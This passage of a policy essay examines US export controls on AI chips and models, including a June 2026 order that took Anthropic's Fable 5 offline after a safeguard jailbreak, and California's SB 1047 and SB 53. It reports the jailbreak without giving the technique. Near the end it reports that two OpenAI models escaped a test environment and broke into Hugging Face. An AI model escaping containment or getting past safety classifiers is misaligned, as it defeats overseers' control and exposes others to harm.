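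Officials can also reduce stockpiling without secrecy. Companies didn't have to comply with the diffusion rule until May 15, but chips shipped from January 13 on counted toward the caps, so a country that rushed to buy would have had less left to buy later. The bureau could have attached the same condition to a proposed rule. This wouldn't work for a complete ban, since buyers would have no future allowance to lose.

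The risk of stockpiling is therefore a good argument for surprise when the government is about to cut off a buyer, but it is a fairly weak argument for surprise with the diffusion rule. The bureau didn't make that argument in the rule and only cited the exemption. There was also little sign of an emergency, since the bureau had spent a year preparing the rule and gave companies four months to comply. The timing makes more sense as a response to Trump's upcoming inauguration on January 20.

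### Rescission and replacement

On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline for complying and commenting, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It told enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Members of Congress had urged the new commerce secretary to withdraw or fundamentally change the rule, which a letter from Rep. McCormick's office called "hastily prepared." Allied governments had also protested. Comments on the rule may have contributed to the decision, but the administration did not wait for them all before announcing it.

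The formal notice took another eighteen months, during which the text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, and companies couldn't be sure which parts still mattered. The bureau removed most of it, including the control on model weights, in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. By then Commerce had used its export powers in a different way, ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models.

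The new rule has no worldwide system of caps. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts:

- Exporters need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.
- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a license, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.
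- Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

The bureau issued this rule, like the diffusion rule, as an interim final rule, with comments due by January 19, 2027. Companies may have seen some of it earlier. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported in August that officials might share the plan with industry as soon as September. But Morrison Foerster's lawyers write that some of the changes were not generally anticipated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so it is unclear how much the government's export specialists contributed.

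This time the public was paying attention. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and returned a week later. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the loophole that let Chinese companies remotely use chips they couldn't buy. The scandal may explain why the rule was published that week, but officials had been working on it for months.

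Renting out those chips had been legal. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing was not an export. A data center company could have followed that advice for years and then had 90 days to get a license. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes contestable claims about whether some past arrangements were legal. If officials had consulted businesses early, they would at least have learned how many had relied on the old advice, but Chinese customers would also have had warning to use the chips while they could.

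### Whether consultation would have saved the diffusion rule

Some of the diffusion rule's problems look fixable. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favored group, so Poland faced a cap while neighboring Germany faced almost no limits, even though goods move freely between them. European diplomats could have explained this as well as Nvidia could. Small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year were exempt from licensing, but only if the buyer dealt directly with the exporter, so a university that bought through a local distributor couldn't use the exemption. The bureau may have excluded distributors on purpose, because they are a common route for smuggling, but distributors could have suggested a safer way to include them.

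The affected firms would not have agreed on how to fix the rule. Anthropic, which buys chips, supported the rule in April 2025 and wanted a lower limit on exempt orders to make smuggling harder. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips abroad and rejected the whole framework. Better drafting might have satisfied distributors and some allies, but not Nvidia, and the president elected in 2024 could have dropped a well-drafted rule as easily as a bad one. A public proposal in early 2024 might have produced a better rule with more defenders, or it might have given Nvidia and foreign governments a year to defeat it.

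The bureau also issued its October 2022 controls on China as an interim final rule, and they have remained the basis of American chip policy under both parties. An export rule drafted in secret can evidently last if enough politicians agree with its purpose.

Those controls did have a technical gap. They restricted chips partly by how fast the chips could exchange data with each other, and Nvidia soon sold China a version of its A100 with connections just slow enough to stay under the limit. The bureau had to change its thresholds a year later. Chip designers could have warned officials before the rule came out, but Nvidia would have lost sales by doing so.

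## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers against two Anthropic models, and the company took both offline in under five hours. The diffusion rule, by comparison, covered nearly the whole world and gave companies four months to comply. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The case complicates the engagement argument because Anthropic had already done most of what its proponents recommend.

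### A voluntary order

President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and help choose those partners. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

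Trump's order also stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized mandatory licensing. That clause limited only what officials could do under that section, and another clause left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department could therefore still require export licenses under a 2018 law.

The framework that Fable 5 might have gone through wasn't due until the 60 days ended on August 1, and Anthropic released the model on June 9. Even so, Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case.

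### What Anthropic had already told the government

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing software flaws before hackers can use them. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests.

Anthropic had worked with the government on both policy and model testing. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes ten weeks of work with officials on the approach behind the June 2 order, after nearly two years of joint pre-release testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in April, according to *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (Axios, 2026). The US government and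 the UK's AI Security Institute were among those that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Yet ten days after Trump signed the June 2 order, Anthropic received another government order with almost no warning.

Anthropic and the government had also had problems over access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access, and officials approved it. The Washington Post reported that the company later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic ended the firm's access when the government asked, but the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

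### From Amazon's call to the withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities when its safeguards should have blocked the request. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

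Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter on the afternoon of June 12. It required a license before Anthropic could make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, and it warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the requirement also covered its own foreign employees. The company shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

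Taking the models offline seems to have been the intention. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realizing the letter meant doing so, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by June 14. The next day, Reuters reported that cybersecurity leaders at major US firms had asked the administration to lift the restrictions because they hampered defense against attacks. Talks had reached an impasse by June 16 but continued, and on June 26 a letter from Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Bove's *Anthropic’s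 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports over 100 partners, all US companies or federal agencies.

Commerce dropped the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to watch for security problems and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell officials about malicious use. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

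- Government testers get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic notifies officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It provides dedicated staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. No such scale existed on June 12, when the two sides were arguing over whether Amazon's finding was serious.

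Anthropic made these commitments after its most powerful public model had been offline for almost three weeks. They resemble conditions that a regulator might attach to a license, but nobody outside the talks could comment on them.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce normally publishes its export restrictions, but an "is-informed" letter like the one Anthropic received is private and binds one company immediately. Export controls are exempt from notice and comment, so Commerce doesn't have to propose the restriction first. Just Security explains that these letters usually concern particular customers who may be involved in weapons work. The worry about stockpiling makes sense for such customers but applies poorly to a model that Anthropic says it had already deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

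Commerce's legal case against Anthropic depends on three claims:

1. An AI model is "technology" under the export regulations.
2. Someone who sends the model a prompt and gets an answer has received a "release" of that technology.
3. A release to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

The third claim is established law, known as the deemed-export rule, but the other two have problems. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks export law most clearly covers a model's weights, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5. A control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Rozenshtein also considers whether individual answers could count as technology, since the regulations cover information necessary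 to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify, but the letter required a license for the models themselves and did not single out any kind of answer.

The remaining possibility is that access to the model counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this, because Commerce explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology doesn't count, and a customer sees Fable 5's answers but never its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival might train its own model on Fable 5's answers to a huge number of questions, a process called distillation. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the machine-readable version of a program, even though a determined engineer can work backward from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation would make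 an answer a release when object code isn't one.

Commerce's past advice on cloud computing also suggests that its export controls don't cover remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the ban also covered Canadians and Germans. The letter also relied on a provision of the 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, although the law ordinarily requires a comment period for such controls.

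On June 15, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal authority for the order plausible. A few days later, Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground." Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing, among other things, that courts should expect clear authorization from Congress for a decision this important. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably made a ruling on that question less likely.

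### Two accounts of June 12

The table compares statements by Anthropic and people close to it with statements by officials. It draws on Anthropic's June 12 statement, posts by David Sacks, who was advising the administration, and unnamed sources quoted by Fortune, Fox Business and Axios, including in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

| Point in dispute | Anthropic's side | Officials' side |
|---|---|---|
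| Before the launch | The government knew the date and approved the release | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June 2 order |
| The jailbreak | Narrow, and it exposed minor flaws that other public models can find | It gave access to dangerous hacking abilities |
| Warning | A call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models, with no details of the threat | Officials had spent hours asking the company to act |
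| The company's response | It never refused to fix anything | It dismissed the problem and refused to fix it or withdraw the model |
| Cause of the letter | A misunderstanding | Anthropic's "recklessness" |

The two sides' accounts of the warning differ less than they appear to, since both say officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down before forcing it to. Several news outlets reported the 90-minute deadline, but it comes from unnamed people close to the company, and neither of Anthropic's posts mentions it. The claim of government approval is also weakly supported. On June 13 a source close to Anthropic told Axios only that the government had not objected, and the claim of "explicit approval" appeared two days later. Anthropic's posts describe joint testing but no approval.

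Sacks wrote that officials gave Amodei a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the model. If the deadline was 90 minutes, Anthropic had little choice but to withdraw it, because the fix required training a new classifier. The official who spoke to Axios also said the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, found the company's first changes inadequate.

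Officials also gave more than one reason for the order. Sacks wrote about the jailbreak, but Lutnick's letter cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A source quoted by Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gave a third explanation, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

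The public evidence favors Anthropic on how serious the jailbreak was. The company reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, but cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Officials say the government ran its own tests, but it has not published a technical case that outsiders could check.

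Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the fix makes the model somewhat less useful to customers and may have added little safety. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI could have held that view and still rejected the first fixes if it wanted this gap closed.

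### Did engagement fail?

Early engagement didn't prevent the order. Fox Business reports that officials at Commerce, the Treasury and the White House felt Anthropic could have avoided it by engaging "on a deeper level," but anyone can say that about a company that talked to the government and was punished anyway. A source familiar with the government's thinking was more specific, telling Axios that the letter would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. This may be true, but a company that pauses a product because officials ask is obeying them, whereas the argument for early engagement is that it gives companies influence.

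Anthropic also had trouble being believed. In the cheap talk model, an official learns more from a company that admits a danger than from one that plays it down. Officials took Anthropic seriously in April when it called Mythos too dangerous for general release, but not in June when it called the jailbreak minor, though it may have been right both times. Amazon's warning was probably easier to believe because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown.

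The talks improved once the two sides had something to test. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, could go line by line with government specialists through how the models behaved under stress, one of Axios' sources said. Agency heads then approved the changes one after another. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic's engagement with "significant progress," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

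But officials faced other pressure. European politicians were citing the shutdown as a reason to stop depending on American AI, and a long ban would have helped Anthropic's foreign competitors. The talks evidently shaped the conditions of the withdrawal, but it is less clear that they caused it.

The order might also discourage labs from being open with the government about their models, warned Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. OpenAI did cooperate, at least at first. It previewed GPT-5.6 to officials and, at their request, released it on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step. The June 2 order had made such cooperation voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to agree after seeing Anthropic's best models taken offline.

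### Missing law, bad conduct or bad blood

Bullock thinks the arguments about who behaved badly distract from the lack of a federal law for such cases. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also blames the lack of a trusted procedure. Rasser proposes giving a government agency 72 hours to check an urgent claim about a model, after which it would choose a proportionate remedy. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a patch and closer monitoring. If Amazon's finding was as minor as Anthropic says, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online under this procedure.

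Anthropic wants a statute too. In an essay that month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favoritism.

Rasser goes too far in saying the episode showed the voluntary approach failing on its own terms, since agencies still had seven weeks to design the framework. A new statute also wouldn't stop officials from sending another export letter unless Congress limited that power. But this explanation doesn't depend on whose account of June 12 is true.

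Anthropic's conduct is easier to criticize in the weeks before the launch than on June 12. It added about 50 organizations to a list that officials had already approved, which was likely to damage their trust. The jailbreak is weaker evidence of recklessness. An administration official complained that Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing a jailbreak was possible, but Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that possibility at the launch, and no developer can currently rule jailbreaks out.

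The June order followed a feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and an administration official told Axios of Anthropic, "They screwed us." Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part. Officials said they left other companies' models alone because none had reached Mythos' level.

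OpenAI's experience suggests that bad relations alone don't explain the government's intervention. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on June 17, and nine days later the company still had to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6. But officials sent OpenAI a request and let it release the model to some customers, while they sent Anthropic a letter threatening criminal penalties. The feud may have had more effect on how harshly officials treated Anthropic than on whether they intervened.

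## What early engagement changes: California's two AI safety bills and after

Anthropic was subject to the June 2026 export order despite its long contact with officials. Officials never published a draft of that order, so companies had no text to improve. Statutes are a fairer test of step 4, the claim that early engagement makes rules better, because legislatures publish successive versions of a bill and companies often put their requests in writing. California's legislature passed two bills on frontier models in two years, both by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

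### Why timing might matter

Whoever writes the first draft of a bill has an advantage. Suppose a draft requires developers to report accidents within 72 hours and a company would prefer 15 days. The company has to find a legislator willing to propose the change, and may have to settle for a week or give up something else. If the draft had set 15 days, the people who wanted 72 hours would have had to do this instead. A company whose ideas reach the drafter early therefore gets more for less effort. The advantage isn't guaranteed, because a legislator who expects companies to bargain can start with a harsher draft.

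Companies can also act before there is a draft, by adopting standards of their own. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), with pollution as their example:

1. Firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Consumers see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. Organizing a campaign is costly.
3. If they campaign, both sides lobby, and the outcome determines how much the firms must cut.

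Suppose a law is worth 100 to consumers and campaigning for it costs them 60. They come out 40 ahead, so they campaign. But if firms voluntarily make cuts worth 40 to consumers, the law would add only another 60, which is what the campaign costs, so consumers gain nothing by campaigning. The firms avoid the law while providing less than half its benefit, and consumers are no worse off than if they had fought for it.

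Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that, around 1990, releases of toxic chemicals fell more in US states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as one would expect if firms were trying to head off a campaign. But there are other possible explanations. For example, customers and employees in those states may have cared more about pollution.

A voluntary standard can also make a law more likely. Once the leading companies follow a practice, legislators can point to them as proof that it is feasible. Those companies then have less reason to resist a law that mostly changes what their competitors do.

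David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different problem of timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct later.

The Collingridge dilemma affects companies' advice as well as officials' rules, because a company that engages early gives advice when it knows least. In a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) wrote that its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, but that applying it to a product launch still uncovered many ambiguities.

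In a second letter that August, Anthropic (2024) described a similar dilemma, writing that regulation was urgent but that methods of reducing the risks were still research problems. It recommended adaptable rules, such as requiring a safety process without prescribing its contents. This advice is sensible by Collingridge's standard, but a company that merely wanted light rules would have recommended the same thing.

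### SB 1047

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Wiener called it a light-touch measure that put the largest AI companies' voluntary commitments into law. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. In July 2024 it had these main provisions:

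- Developers had to write a safety and security protocol. Their testing had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause a catastrophe.
- They had to be able to shut a model down, and outside auditors had to check their compliance.
- Cloud companies had to verify the identity of customers who bought large amounts of computing power.
- A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance. The state could sue a developer for large penalties before any harm had occurred.

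Anthropic did not engage early. It sent its first letter on July 23, two months after the state Senate passed the bill, and promised its support if legislators made all the changes it requested. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what went into it. Unless a catastrophe was imminent, the state could punish a company only for failing to publish or follow its plan, or for lying about it. If a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had contributed to it, the company would share the liability. Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal.

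Some of the requests drew on what Anthropic had learned from testing models. The bill required developers to describe their tests in detail before training began. Training can take months, and Anthropic said it was impractical to specify every test that far ahead. Anthropic also pointed out a passage that might have kept outside testers away from any model that hadn't yet been tested. Correcting such mistakes would help the public as well as the company. Other requests mostly reduced the company's own exposure. Anthropic wanted to abolish the new agency, narrow the protections for whistleblowers, and have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident.

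Wiener announced amendments on August 15, which Calvin lists in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of one of the sponsors. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, the penalty of perjury, and a rule that would have made developers and cloud companies charge uniform prices. Developers would have to record their tests before releasing a model instead of before training it. Someone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model would have no duties under the bill. Anthropic had proposed that figure.

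On August 21 Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but wasn't certain. It also complained that the bill's supporters had underrated unnecessary burdens until very late.

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener the same day, arguing that the federal government should handle the national security and competitiveness questions raised by frontier models. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to putting state agencies in charge of risks such as biological weapons. But it didn't call any of the safety duties unworkable or suggest better wording, even though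 it thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement. Drafters could therefore learn almost nothing from OpenAI's letter, unlike Anthropic's.

Google and Meta also had objections, while xAI's Elon Musk endorsed the bill. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and that a regulatory framework should rest on empirical evidence. But he rejected the idea that California should leave the matter to the federal government. Anthropic had helped improve a bill that never took effect, and Newsom's stated reasons for the veto had little to do with either company's main complaint.

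### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by three scholars, Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their final report in June 2025 recommended more transparency about safety practices, reporting of serious incidents, and stronger whistleblower protections. Wiener then expanded SB 53, which until then had covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Two of SB 1047's sponsors backed the new bill, as did the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group.

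Most of the law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires them to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part;
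- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- give employees who work on these risks a way to raise concerns anonymously, and not punish them for reporting serious dangers.

A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, and a company may release a risky model if its framework allows it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor.

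Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, four days before the Assembly voted. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic also wanted the law to require more detail about tests and to let regulators update the rules.

OpenAI instead asked California, in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had committed to working with CAISI, so it would probably have had no new duties. Legislators gave it much less, letting developers follow a federal standard instead of California's for incident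 reports, but only if the state has found that standard at least as strict.

Google, Meta and OpenAI were also pressing Congress and the White House to block state AI rules that summer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) listed no frontier developer among the bill's registered supporters or opponents as of September 9. Most of the public objections came from trade associations, including the Chamber of Progress, which has Google as a member.

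### What changed, and who had asked

Legislators also added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. The table follows the main provisions through both bills.

| Provision | SB 1047, July 2024 | SB 1047 after amendment | SB 53 as signed | Who had asked for the change |
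|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | "Reasonable care," judged partly by the safety plan | Company must follow its own framework | Anthropic |
| Penalties before any harm | For breaking the bill's standards | Only for imminent risk or threat | Up to $1 million for breaking disclosure and reporting rules or the company's own framework | Anthropic, in similar terms |
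| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | Board, plus an existing agency | None | Anthropic |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in emergencies | Anthropic, for 15 days |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required | Required | None | Anthropic |
| Outside audits | Required | Required, with binding rules for auditors | Optional | Industry, according to CSIS |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Required | Not required | AI companies among others, according to CSIS |
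| Federal substitute | None | None | For incident reports | OpenAI, for the whole law |

SB 53 looks a lot like what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but it omits the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had called the core of its plan. In its August 2024 letter, the company had warned that if a law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 goes a little further than transparency alone, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own promises, but the company still chooses what to promise.

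As with comments to agencies, a request that matches the final text may not have caused it. Anthropic asked for 15 days, for example, but legislators could have taken that figure from the European code, which also allows 15 days for some incidents. Calvin attributes the August 2024 amendments to conversations with academics and open-source developers as well as industry.

The changes also weren't all improvements for the public. The better timing for tests probably helped, but the longer deadline for incident reports is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that 72 hours would distract people still dealing with the incident. That is plausible, but it would also serve the interests of a company that would rather report later. New York chose 72 hours for its own law, so officials may eventually be able to compare the two deadlines.

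### Other reasons for a lighter law

The veto of Wiener's SB 1047 could alone explain most of the difference between that bill and SB 53. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, so he had good reason to base SB 53 on the recommendations of Newsom's own experts, whatever the companies said. If opposition to SB 1047 helped cause the veto, the companies that fought the bill may have done more to lighten SB 53 than the one that offered amendments. That would be evidence that lobbying hard works, which is not quite what step 4 claims.

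Both bills drew heavy lobbying. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment. On August 19, after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added flexibility but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill. Many of the meetings and calls were private, so nobody can isolate the effect of one company's letter.

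Newsom's stated reasons don't settle the matter either. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but he signed SB 53, which kept the same computing threshold and was narrower still because it reserved most of its duties for companies with high revenue. That objection may have mattered less to him than the burden on companies, or he may have thought a narrow scope more acceptable in a law that mainly requires disclosure.

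Circumstances had also changed by 2025. More companies had published safety frameworks, so a law requiring them would cost less to comply with. Congress had also considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A company that expected states to keep legislating had more reason to accept a mild California law, which other states might copy. With only two bills, both by the same senator, a comparison can't hold these factors constant.

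### From company policies to state law

The history of the safety framework is better evidence that moving early matters. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing similar policies. SB 1047 would have required such plans and added state oversight and liability. SB 53 kept the plans and dropped most of the rest. The legislature wrote into the law that the major developers had already made these frameworks "an industry best practice," and said it was acting because not all of them reported enough.

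Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until that December, after negotiating changes. CSIS reports that earlier versions required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers, and barred companies from deploying high-risk models. The final version dropped all of these provisions and adopted California's revenue threshold. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect," with bills elsewhere moving quickly toward a milder version once it was law in California.

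Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which has the same kind of transparency rules but also requires outside auditors to verify that companies follow their own safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Bullock noted that the federal discussion draft that June also borrowed some of SB 53's wording.

A practice that one company adopted in 2023 was law in three states within three years. In the Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model, voluntary action can stop a campaign for regulation by making a law less worthwhile, but here campaigners used the companies' own commitments to argue for a law. The Secure AI Project and its allies told legislators that SB 53's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing." The voluntary frameworks may still have helped prevent a stronger law. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI cited its voluntary commitments to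 the White House as part of a federal effort that it said California should leave alone.

CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. One explanation is that companies wrote the template and left out anything they didn't want to do. CSIS itself describes the process as coevolution, in which the same small group of companies, academics and advocates worked on the state bills, the European code and the voluntary commitments between 2023 and 2025. Advocacy groups sponsored both California bills, so companies didn't literally write the law, but they did supply the only model of AI safety regulation that legislators could describe as already working.

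### Where the light duties fell short

A law that makes companies keep their own promises can discourage them from promising much. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, which should have triggered extra safeguards under the framework. A company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse. Even California's maximum fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the full law covers.

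SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which began when two models escaped an internal test environment. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the law, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or is injured, the damage is catastrophic, or the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe.

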